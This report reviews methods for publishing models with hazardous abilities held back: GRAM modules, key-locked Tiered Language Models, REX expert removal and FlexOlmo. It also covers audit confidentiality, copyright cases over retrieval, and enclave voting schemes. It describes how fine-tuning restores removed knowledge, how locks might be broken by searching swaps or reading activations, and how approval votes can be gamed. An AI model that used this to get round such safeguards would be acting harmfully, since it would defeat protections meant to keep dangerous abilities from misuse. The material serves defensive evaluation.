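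h<sub>out</sub> = Σ<sub>i=1…N</sub> m<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>)

where h<sub>in</sub> is the list of numbers entering the layer, E<sub>1</sub> is the core module, E<sub>2</sub> to E<sub>N</sub> are the auxiliary modules, and m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. In a model with virology and cybersecurity modules, switching off cybersecurity leaves the sum of the core's output and the virology module's output.

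The model trains on two kinds of batch:

- **Auxiliary batches** contain text on one sensitive subject, such as virology. The core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the virology module, but updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
- **Core batches** contain everything else. The core runs and learns every time. Occasionally (20% of the time in the main experiment) a randomly chosen auxiliary module runs and learns too, so that the core works well with or without a module attached.

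The core therefore learns directly from some virology text even when every label is correct. Roland and colleagues allow this because it improves the model. In a small test, never updating the core on auxiliary batches gave the cleanest separation but made the model worse at the subjects it was meant to keep.

### Reading the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the text and record its loss on each subject during training. Another model's compute ratio on a subject is the number of steps the ordinary model needed to match that model's loss, divided by the number the ordinary model needed to reach its final loss. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology papers only as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000. The GRAM model's compute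 ratio for virology is then 0.6.

A model can get better at predicting virology papers just by learning English and the general style of scientific writing, so even a model that has never seen one scores well above zero. The 60% figure therefore doesn't mean the model has kept 60% of its knowledge of virology. The sensible comparison is with a filtered model.

The first experiment used models with 26 million weights and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including "Alien Encounters", stood in for sensitive subjects. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separate models trained on filtered stories, and with branched fine-tuning, which trains one model on the core text and then fine-tunes it separately for each topic. Some branches changed all the weights, while others used LoRA, which leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They also tested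 MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted topics as uncertain as possible.

| Method | Core stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning to recover them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branches, all weights | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
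| Branches, LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched the filtered models in every column. The branched models scored lower on the removed topics, but they were also worse at the core stories, so part of the difference is probably because they were weaker models overall. A little fine-tuning mostly reversed unlearning, bringing the ratio back to 0.98. Turning GRAM's module off also changed what it wrote. Given the start of a story about a boy woken by a whirring noise, it wrote about a small glowing alien with the module on and tiny robots working in the fields with it off.

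### From children's stories to virology

A second experiment used models with 800 million weights and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. The training text had about 16 billion core tokens and 40 million on each subject. GRAM and the LoRA branches were both nearly as good as filtering at keeping and removing subjects. Fine-tuning again undid most of the unlearning.

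The similar results for LoRA matter because adapters are already common and simpler to use. GRAM did better when modules were combined. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four GRAM modules, the model performed about as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone. Doing the same with four LoRA adapters made the model worse at everything measured. Four modules that work in any combination give 16 (2<sup>4</sup>) versions of one model.

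GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training text for a model with 400 million weights. The compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which treated unlabelled virology as ordinary text. Absorption may explain the difference, though Roland and colleagues did not test this directly. They also had to shrink the auxiliary modules to an eighth of their usual size to get a good result, so GRAM may need careful adjustment for each collection of text.

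GRAM saves more training when a developer wants more versions of a model. Roland and colleagues wanted five versions, one with no sensitive subjects and four with one each. Filtering requires a complete training run for each version, while GRAM needs only one run in total, a fifth as much training. If a company wanted only a public version and a complete version for its own use, filtering would take two runs and GRAM would halve the training. GRAM would save nothing if the company wanted only the public version.

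### Does GRAM improve with scale?

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, training the larger models on more text. They reported results for the version that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed the unwanted subjects more completely as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small ordinary model improves at a subject mostly by learning general language, whereas a larger one learns more that is specific to the subject, which a filtered model cannot pick up from other text.

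The evidence is thinner at the largest sizes because each method was run only once at 2 billion weights and once at 5 billion. GRAM's score on the subject it kept also jumped unexpectedly at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined gradients at that size, which made their earlier settings too strong.

Resistance to fine-tuning also appeared to improve with scale, but the test became easier to pass as models grew. Roland and colleagues used the same amount of text to try to recover a subject at every model size, 512 sequences or about half a million tokens. That was 1.3% of the training text on each subject at 800 million weights but only about 0.2% at 5 billion, so a smaller recovery was to be expected. The attack on filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, almost 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say their attack models "a limited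 adversary" and expect a larger one to recover part of the removed ability.

### Locking an ability with a secret key

A company using GRAM would publish the model without its sensitive modules. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing all the weights but locking some abilities with a secret key. Anyone can run the resulting Tiered Language Model in its public mode. The key lists pairs of components to swap, and swapping them turns the same weights into a model with extra abilities.

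The key affects about 5% of the weights. Each swap exchanges two attention heads, or two single units from the blocks that process each token, always between different layers. Swapping parts of a finished model would wreck it, so the developer has to prepare for the key from the start of training, in two stages.

1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. The swappable weights learn only when the key is applied, while the others learn in both modes. The public mode therefore comes to rely mainly on weights that the key doesn't move.
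2. The developer applies the key, freezes the other weights, and trains the swappable ones on private text. A penalty discourages any change in the public mode's predictions. The quantity to reduce is L = L<sub>private</sub> + β·R, where L<sub>private</sub> is the loss on the private text, R measures how far the public mode has drifted, and β sets how much the drift counts.

El Feghali and colleagues tested models with 180 million and 650 million weights. They trained the larger one on four billion tokens of Spanish, and it improved steadily with the key but not at all without it. It also learned to follow instructions only in the keyed mode. An AI judge preferred its answers in that mode more than 85% of the time, compared with about 15% for the public mode. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

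Training the model in the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step takes only about 5% more compute. The 180-million-parameter model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss on public text.

### How strong is the lock?

Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it. Nobody can bring out a removed capability, but a suppressed one remains in the model and may re-emerge. A Tiered Language Model deliberately keeps the restricted capability in weights that everyone can download, so its safety depends on nobody finding another way to reach that capability.

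El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies. They first fine-tuned its public mode on half the biographies, but the model recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the text. Locks that use a password in the prompt are much weaker, because fine-tuning on a modest number of examples can open them. Next, they applied only part of the key. The model recalled almost nothing until they had more than 90% of the correct swaps. Finally, they looked for signs of the key in the weights. A simple test partly identified which components the key moves, but did not show how to pair them.

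These are good results for secrets that exist nowhere else. They are much weaker evidence that the lock would protect knowledge of virology, which an attacker could teach to the public mode from textbooks without looking for the key. The lock also has no mathematical proof of security, and El Feghali and colleagues note that someone with a lot of computing power could search for the right swaps or study the model's activations.

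The key takes up about 13 kilobytes for the model with 650 million weights and an estimated 266 kilobytes for one with 100 billion. The developer can easily send a file that small to an approved laboratory, but somebody there could also post it online. The developer could not then change the lock on copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

Locked abilities also make an open-weight model less transparent. An outsider could study every published weight and still not know what the model does with a key, or how many keys exist. El Feghali and colleagues built one model with three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish. They also cite TrojanNet, an earlier system that hid a secret network inside an ordinary one by rearranging its weights. An evaluator would need to test each keyed mode as well as the public one, perhaps in an enclave if the developer wouldn't hand over the keys.

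### Moving knowledge in a finished model

GRAM and Tiered Language Models both require a new training run, so neither helps with models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes REX, which starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token.

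REX adds eight new experts to each layer. They begin as copies of the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, and REX weakens the originals. During further training, both kinds of text can change the router, but hazardous text can change only the new experts and general text only the original ones. The router also learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to remove some of the remaining hazardous knowledge.

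Jin and colleagues tested three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights. Their main test was WMDP, the multiple-choice set used in *Deep Ignorance*, on which random guessing would score 25%. They also fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, from which they had removed life-science material. The table shows the percentage of biology questions each model answered correctly.

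| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Developer fine-tunes with the experts attached, then removes them | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Someone fine-tunes the model after removal and cleanup | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| For comparison: RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

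Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% for Qwen3.5, which is far better than the 78.3% for RMU alone. The lower figure is the right one for a developer that wants to finish training a model before releasing it. While the new experts are attached, they absorb much of the hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return, and the developer then removes them.

Someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts, so the 63.0% score is the better guide to what happens after release. It is almost the same as the score before the cleanup. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning undid the cleanup in these two models and left only the effect of removing the experts. The fine-tuning text contained no biology, whereas an attacker would include some.

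REX did better on cybersecurity questions. After the same direct fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 35.9% on them, compared with 57.6% for the original model. However, a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a model can find a new flaw in a program.

Removing hazardous biology knowledge also removed some useful biology knowledge. On the biology and health subjects of a general exam, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone, while the two versions differed by only one percentage point on the other subjects.

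### Modules that different owners train

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) divides a model by who owns the training data, so that organisations can contribute to a shared model without handing over their text. Each organisation downloads the same public model, freezes it, and trains one additional expert beside it on its own data. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, the organisations can later combine their experts without training them together.

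Shi and colleagues started with a public model of 7 billion weights and added experts for seven kinds of text, including news, code and academic papers. The combined model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion for each token. Its average score on 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. A smaller version with four experts scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the text together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

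Anyone running the combined model can leave out an expert. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. Removing an expert guarantees that its owner's text no longer influences the model, because only that expert learned from it. However, the model may still have the same knowledge from the public text or another expert. FlexOlmo is therefore better suited to respecting data owners' wishes than to withholding a dangerous subject.

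Publishing an expert can also reveal some of its training text. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many they could complete almost word for word. The mathematics model alone reproduced 1.6% and the combined model 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for a public model that was not trained on them.

### What the four methods publish and withhold

| | GRAM | Tiered Language Models | REX | FlexOlmo |
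|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | The core and any harmless modules | All the weights | The model without its hazardous experts | The public model and any experts whose owners agree |
| Withheld | The sensitive modules | A list of swaps | The hazardous experts | The other experts |
| Who can unlock it | Whoever has the module, at first the developer | Whoever has the key | Whoever has the experts, at first the developer | Each data owner |
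| After fine-tuning | About as resistant as filtering, in a small test | Fine-tuning on some secret facts did not reveal others | More resistant than unlearning, but much of the knowledge returned | Not tested for recovering a missing subject |
| Largest model tested | 5 billion weights | 650 million | 35 billion | 37 billion |

GRAM looks the most promising for keeping a subject out of a published model, especially if the developer cannot label all the relevant text. If the labels are good and the developer needs only one public version, filtering is simpler and at least as effective. REX is useful mainly for already-trained models. A Tiered Language Model could suit private facts, such as a company's internal records, but using one to store knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon would be risky.

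All four are safer if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Users then cannot fine-tune the model freely or attach a leaked module, and the developer can switch abilities on for approved customers without running a separate model for each group. Roland and colleagues suggest this use in addition to open release. But outsiders would again have to take the developer's word for which modules were running, unless an enclave attested to them.

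### What remains unshown for the largest models

The open-weight model GLM-5.1 has about 20 times as many weights as the largest FlexOlmo model, 150 times as many as the largest GRAM model and more than 1,100 times as many as the largest Tiered Language Model. GRAM's results improved as the models grew to 5 billion weights, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the trend continues in larger models.

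After learning to predict text, leading models also go through a lot of training in following instructions, solving problems and working as agents. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this training would strengthen or weaken GRAM's separation. It would also be hard to decide which module should learn from an agent's work. An agent fixing a faulty web server might use programming, planning and knowledge of security flaws within a few minutes, and a single label for the whole task would put all three in the same module.

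The published measurements don't settle whether removing a module removes a dangerous ability. GRAM's main results measure text prediction, and REX's measure performance on multiple-choice questions. A better test would compare how far people or agents get on a realistic task with and without the module. It should also let them paste scientific papers into the prompt, since doing so helped the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

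Roland and colleagues accept that when harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method. They add that GRAM would take significant work to put into production and that leading developers may not want the extra complexity.

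## What happens to intellectual property?

When an outside evaluator tests a company's model, the company owns the model, the evaluator owns the test, and authors and publishers own much of the text used to train the model. Secrecy helps the company and the evaluator, because a hidden model or test is worth more than a public one. It does little for authors, who have usually published their work already and want a say in how companies use it.

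### What a developer stands to lose

Developers rely mainly on trade-secret law. A patent would require them to publish the invention, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since a training program, not a person, produces them. In both the United States and the European Union, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, is valuable for that reason, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. The law forbids theft and breach of confidence but lets competitors work out the same information for themselves. A company could sue whoever leaked its weights, but once thousands of people had copies, it could hardly make the weights secret again.

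The architecture and inference code are also valuable, because competitors could learn from them which designs work and how to run a model cheaply. Encryption doesn't hide a file's size, which can reveal roughly how many weights a model has. For example, a model that takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight has about 70 billion weights. If the evaluator hosts the enclave, the company may therefore want to pad the file.

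The 2024 pilot left GPT-2's architecture visible to the outside researcher. The allow-listed redaction described earlier can now hide much of the code, but mock files may still reveal parts of the architecture. Trask and colleagues gave each mock the same attributes and interface as the real file, so that code written for one would run on the other. This reveals little if the evaluator only sends questions and reads answers. But if the evaluator tests the model's internals, a faithful mock could show how many layers the model has and how many numbers each layer produces.

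### Reasons for refusing deeper access

Developers have reason to be cautious, because activations and gradients could help someone copy a model, an evaluator may later work for a competitor, and nobody can undo a leak. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training methods in 2023.

Critics answer that secrecy also shields companies from scrutiny, since companies decide what to call a trade secret. A list of failed safety tests may be of little use to a competitor but very embarrassing to the developer. The origin of the training data can be embarrassing too. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had acquired lawfully but could not build a central library from pirated copies, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). An evaluator who saw only the model's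 answers could not have reliably found out where the books came from.

Sharing a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement does not normally end its legal protection, and financial auditors routinely read their clients' secrets. Both facts weaken a company's case for using trade secrecy to refuse an evaluator access. An enclave weakens it further if the evaluator only wants to run a calculation on the weights, because the weights stay hidden and the parties can limit what the result reveals. A company that still refuses needs a better reason, such as cost. An enclave does much less to settle disputes over internal documents, because someone has to read them and ask questions about them.

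### The evaluator's test

Copyright probably covers the wording of a private test but not the knowledge it tests. A company that saw the questions could teach its model the answers in different words, perhaps without infringing anything. Evaluators therefore depend on secrecy as much as developers do.

If an evaluator spent $200,000 on a secret test, which is less than the WMDP benchmark cost to create, and used it on 20 models, each score would cost $10,000. If the questions leaked during the first evaluation, the evaluator would have spent the full $200,000 on one score and would need new questions for the next model.

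Whoever pays for a test may also get to see it. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch said it was keeping a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see.

Secret tests also make results hard for the public to interpret. If an institute reports three dangerous answers out of 500, outsiders cannot judge whether the questions were difficult or whether the institute defined "dangerous" sensibly. The company can't easily contest the result either, because it never saw the questions. If two institutes with different secret tests reached opposite verdicts, nobody else could explain the disagreement.

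Independent reviewers could settle some of these disputes, or the institute could do so by publishing the questions after retiring them. If it had published a hash of the questions before the test, anyone could confirm that the published questions were the ones used.

### What a separate datastore offers authors

A retrieval model could give authors more control, because a developer can delete their text from a datastore without retraining the model. SILO, a 2023 model by Min and colleagues, trains on low-risk text and looks up the rest. It predates any US court ruling on whether training a large language model is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. Min and colleagues argue that crediting sources and removing text on request would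 strengthen a developer's defence. The same features would help developers comply with the EU's data-protection law, which lets people ask companies to correct or erase their personal data.

Min and colleagues tested the effect of deletion on the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured how well SILO predicted each book with the other six in its datastore and with none of them. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six and 16.5 without them, compared with 17.4 for SILO with no datastore. Deleting the books removed 80% of the datastore's benefit ((16.5 − 12.9) ÷ (17.4 − 12.9)). The rest came from books outside the series, which J.K. Rowling would have no right to remove.

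SILO can also identify the passage behind a prediction. When it predicted the prison name "Azkaban" in the sixth Harry Potter novel, its closest match was a sentence from the fourth. Min and colleagues suggest that owners could receive credit or payment each time their text contributes to a prediction, and could set different terms for training on it and for looking it up. But a newspaper review that mentioned Azkaban might match just as well, so someone would have to decide whether the reviewer or the novelist should be paid.

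Min and colleagues acknowledge that using SILO still requires permission where crediting the source is not enough, and that a model can still copy stored text. Even SILO's training text carries some risk, because a book that is out of copyright in the United States may still be under copyright elsewhere.

### Attribution-based control

OpenMined wants data owners to decide which individual predictions they support. Its *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* sets two conditions for this. Owners must control how much they contribute to each prediction, and users must control which sources each prediction relies on.

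OpenMined's position paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) explains why ordinary models fail both conditions. Once owners hand over a copy of their data, the developer controls that copy. Training then adds together the effects of many documents, and each document's contribution can't be recovered from the sum, just as 7 could be 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. An owner's data must therefore support every future prediction or none, and most owners choose none.

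The paper proposes leaving common knowledge, such as grammar, in the model's weights and keeping more specific knowledge on servers that its owners control. A hospital could then let its records inform an answer to a doctor but not to an insurer. Enclaves or encryption would protect the records, and digital signatures would show where they came from.

This depends on three assumptions that the paper says still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to a source, divide the specific knowledge by owner, and combine the pieces efficiently. The paper relies heavily on RETRO matching GPT-3's performance, but RETRO's weights seem to hold about as much knowledge as an ordinary model's. Several of the paper's other results come from recognising handwritten digits, which is much easier than writing text. FlexOlmo, which gives each data owner a removable expert,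 is better evidence that a model can divide knowledge by owner.

OpenMined estimates that a million times more data exists than AI companies now use. By its own figures, people write only about 3,500 times as much text in a year as the largest training set contains, so the higher estimate presumably includes video and other data. Much of the text is private messages, which many people would not contribute on any terms. Data owners could not review millions of requests, so they would have to rely on automatic rules. They also could not take back an answer once a user had read it.

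### How US copyright law treats retrieval

In 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* considered retrieval separately from training. The Office concluded that RAG involves copying works, whether a company stores them in its own database or fetches them when a user asks a question. It also thought that summarising a retrieved news article was less likely than linking to it to be "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. On this view, a company that puts copyrighted books in a datastore needs permission or a legal defence, just as it would for training.

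Keeping text out of the weights still has a legal advantage. The Office wrote that if a model has memorised a substantial part of a work, copying its weights may infringe copyright, even when done by someone who had no part in the training. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model copies its weights. If the model never trained on an author's text, this problem mostly disappears.

The Office's views do not bind the courts. It issued a pre-publication version of the report less than 24 hours before its head was dismissed, and Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* describes the report's legal weight as unclear. Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* criticises much of the reasoning, including the theory that large volumes of AI-generated work can harm the market for existing works.

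### The lawsuits over retrieved answers

*The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026) reviews three early decisions on whether copyright claims over AI summaries could go ahead. In April 2025 a New York judge dismissed a news organisation's claim over summaries by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot because the summaries were not similar enough to its articles. In October the same judge let novelists pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of the "Game of Thrones" books, which included the books' plots and characters. In November another judge let publishers continue their case against the AI company Cohere, whose system had reproduced most of a *New Yorker* article almost unchanged. As of February 2026, no court had decided whether such summaries could be fair use.

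That question remains open in the news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2026 the publishers argued that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The public can read only a redacted version of their brief. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers, who say the case involves 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling in early November.

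Other cases concern Perplexity, a company that answers questions using web pages it looks up. CNN sued it in May 2026 after the two failed to agree on a licence (Stelter, 2026, *CNN sues Perplexity over alleged AI copyright theft*). Perplexity replied that it is not liable for automated responses to users' prompts (Varona, 2026, *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*). The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune had already argued in their own suit that Perplexity built the system with copied news and cannot blame its users (Moreno, 2026, *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs*). Other publishers, including Le Monde and Der Spiegel, have signed deals with the company.

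In an Indian case, the news agency ANI complained that ChatGPT had copied its articles, but most of them had appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned them in training. The judge's preliminary view was that the similarities came from retrieval, according to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*. The interim ruling treated training as permitted research but left open whether retrieved answers communicate the articles to the public, which could require permission.

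### What the ROSS ruling adds

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to write training questions for ROSS. The court ruled against ROSS even though the search engine never showed users the headnotes, only passages from court opinions, which are free to copy.

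According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the judges accepted that copying works to build a search tool can be transformative, but only if the tool serves a different function from the original. ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, and had used the headnotes because that was easier than working from the opinions alone. The judges also found that ROSS had harmed a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

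National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports that the judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In a footnote, they said ROSS's product differed from generative AI because it could not write original text. The ruling therefore does not settle the cases against OpenAI or Perplexity. But publishers could use its reasoning about search tools, particularly against a service whose answers save readers a visit to the newspaper's website.

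The ruling on licensing could also help publishers, because deals like Perplexity's, or a working system of payment per prediction, would be evidence of a market that unlicensed copying harms. According to the National Law Review, whether such evidence would count against a highly transformative generative model is still unsettled.

### Does retrieval lower the legal risk?

Two California judges found in 2025 that training on books could be fair use, although one warned that a flood of competing AI-generated work could defeat that defence in a stronger case. SILO would therefore move copyrighted text from training, which some US judges have approved, to retrieval, which none had approved by February 2026.

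| | Text used for training | Text kept only in a datastore |
|---|---|---|
| When copying happens | While collecting the text and training on it | While filling the datastore, and again during lookup |
| Publishing the weights | May distribute memorised passages | Does not distribute the stored text |
| Removing a work | Usually requires retraining | Requires deleting its entries |
| Proving that the model used a work | Difficult | Easier with a record of lookups |

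Retrieval moves much of the legal risk from training to output, but the remaining risk is easier to manage. A developer who lost a case over a datastore could delete the disputed text and keep the model. Developers could also license text from each owner and remove it when the licence ended. However, a record of every lookup would be as useful to a publisher's lawyers as it would be for calculating royalties. This arrangement benefits a developer who licenses the datastore much more than one who fills it without permission.

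### Who may publish the result of a confidential audit?

An enclave controls who receives a result but not what they do with it. Copyright gives the developer little control either, because it doesn't protect facts such as scores, and the evaluator normally owns the copyright in its report. The developer's main way to prevent publication is the contract under which it grants access. AVERI's report on Gemini stayed confidential, while METR published its investigation of OpenAI's agents after OpenAI had the chance to remove non-public information.

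If a company can choose which results to publish, the published results can be misleading even when every test is run honestly. Suppose a borderline model has an even chance of passing any one test, and four evaluators test it independently. The company would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one passing result to publish (1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>).

The EU AI Act does not give auditors a general right to publish. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts, and request access to the models, including to source code. Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. It makes an exception for cases covered by the EU's trade-secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies should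 publish summaries of their safety reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

A regulator could therefore know that a model had failed a test while the public knew very little about it. Publishing the model's name, the test date and whether it passed would reveal almost nothing about its design, so protecting trade secrets does not require withholding them. The company and the evaluator could agree before the test to publish those facts whatever the result, with a fixed delay if the company needed time to repair a dangerous fault. They could also program the enclave to send the signed result to a public log, so that neither side could suppress it later.

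## Can shared control of an enclave replace open weights?

An enclave can enforce an agreement with a company about who uses its model, as well as one about publishing results. In 2024, OpenMined suggested rules for sharing control among a company, a regulator and an ethics committee. Under one of them, the enclave would permit a use, such as fine-tuning, only if at least two of the three approved. Control could also be shared across a whole country, so that any two people out of potentially millions could approve a use. OpenMined argued that the model would then "feel" open because almost no use would be blocked, although nobody could download the weights.

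### How an enclave could count votes

OpenMined left out most of the engineering, but the tools described earlier are enough for a simple version. The program inside the enclave stores each approver's public key and the number of approvals needed, say two. A user submits a request, which could be a single prompt or a year-long research project. Approvers who agree sign a hash of the request with their private keys, and the enclave runs it after receiving two valid signatures. Nobody can quietly lower the threshold to one, because that would change the program's hash.

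The approvers can also split the key that decrypts the weights among themselves, so that none of them can start the model alone. Cryptographers do this by choosing a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. The company gets the point (1, 10), the regulator (2, 13) and the ethics committee (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, but one point does not. Real systems use far larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. If the approvers send their points directly to the enclave, it can rebuild the key without showing it to any of them.

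Shared control protects only the copy in the enclave. The company still has the original weights and could run them on an ordinary server under its own rules. Customers could refuse any answer that lacked an enclave's signature, which would make the public service subject to the vote, but they couldn't see how the company used the model internally. To control internal use as well, the other approvers would need to inspect the company, or the company would have to train the model inside an enclave, which current enclaves can't usually support at scale.

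### What the votes would let through

A reviewer who mistakenly approves only 1% of harmful requests seems fairly reliable. If three such reviewers decide independently, the chance that at least two approve a harmful request is 3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.03%. For n reviewers who each approve with probability p, the chance of at least two approvals is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> − np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>

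With 1,000 reviewers, this comes to 99.95%. On average, ten of them would approve a harmful request, and it needs only two.

The table also assumes that each reviewer approves 90% of legitimate requests.

| Approval rule | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1% | 90% |
| All three of three | 0.0001% | 73% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 97% |
| Any two of 10 | 0.4% | Nearly 100% |
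| Any two of 100 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| Any two of 1,000 | 99.95% | Nearly 100% |
| At least 100 of 1,000 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100% |

Two-of-three approval does better than a single reviewer on both counts. Expanding the pool from 10 reviewers to 1,000, while still requiring approval from any two, barely helps ordinary users, who already get through, but it admits almost every harmful request. The larger pool does help people whose harmless projects look strange. If only 5% of reviewers would approve such a project, it has about a 9% chance of passing with 10 reviewers and is almost certain to pass with 1,000. Open weights are valuable partly because nobody has to explain an odd idea to a committee, but an approval rule loose enough to let odd projects through would also let dangerous ones through.

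The last row resembles another of OpenMined's suggestions, in which thousands of people vote and a use needs approval from a fixed percentage. At least 100 people would have to approve every request, and the ideal-looking result depends on reviewers making independent mistakes. A good cover story could fool them all. Suppose 1% of harmful requests deceive every reviewer and the rest deceive nobody. Each reviewer is still wrong about 1% of harmful requests, but both the 100-of-1,000 rule and the two-of-three rule now let through 1% of them. For the two-of-three rule, that is about 34 times as many as when mistakes are independent.

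People can also exploit the rules deliberately. Under the any-two rule, a voter who wants to misuse the model needs only one accomplice or a second account. Under two-of-three approval, someone who could resubmit a harmful request 1,000 times to fresh reviewers would have about a 26% chance of getting it approved, so the enclave should keep a record of refusals. A company that appointed the ethics committee might effectively control two of the three votes and could overrule the regulator.

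OpenMined expected that enough reviewers, or automatic review, could make decisions seem instantaneous. If a service received a million requests a day and three people each spent a minute on every request, it would need 6,250 reviewers working eight-hour days. Everyday requests would therefore need automatic review, much like the guardrails on today's closed services, except that several parties would have agreed on the rules. Human votes are better suited to larger decisions, such as whether a laboratory may fine-tune the model.

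### Separate approvers for separate abilities

OpenMined's combined design, with a separate enclave and group of approvers for each sensitive subject, would need far fewer votes. A translator could download the published part without asking permission, while a vaccine laboratory would apply to the biology approvers.

Some projects would need approval from more than one group. A team securing the software of a DNA synthesiser, for example, might need both the biology and the cybersecurity sections. If each group used two-of-three approval, with the reviewers in the table, the team would have about a 94% chance of getting both approvals (0.972<sup>2</sup>). A legitimate project that needed four sections would have about an 89% chance of getting all four approvals.

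The removable modules described earlier suit this design better than OpenMined's original datastore, because they can hold skills as well as facts. But a GRAM module works alongside the core in every layer, so if a laboratory ran the core on its own computer and the module in a distant enclave, the two would have to exchange activations many times for each word. The laboratory could also record the module's inputs and outputs and use them to train a copy. Running both in the enclave would be more practical, but the laboratory would then have to send its data there.

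### What open-weight users would lose

Advocates of open weights don't consider a model open if people need permission to use it, however quickly the permission comes. Someone with the weights can fine-tune a model on confidential data, study its internals, or rerun an experiment years after the developer has retired the model. An enclave could support much of this work, but only while somebody kept it running and the approvers agreed. It also hides a user's plans from the machine's owner but not from the approvers, who can't judge a project without knowing what it is. A start-up, for example, might not want a regulator and a committee to read about its next product.

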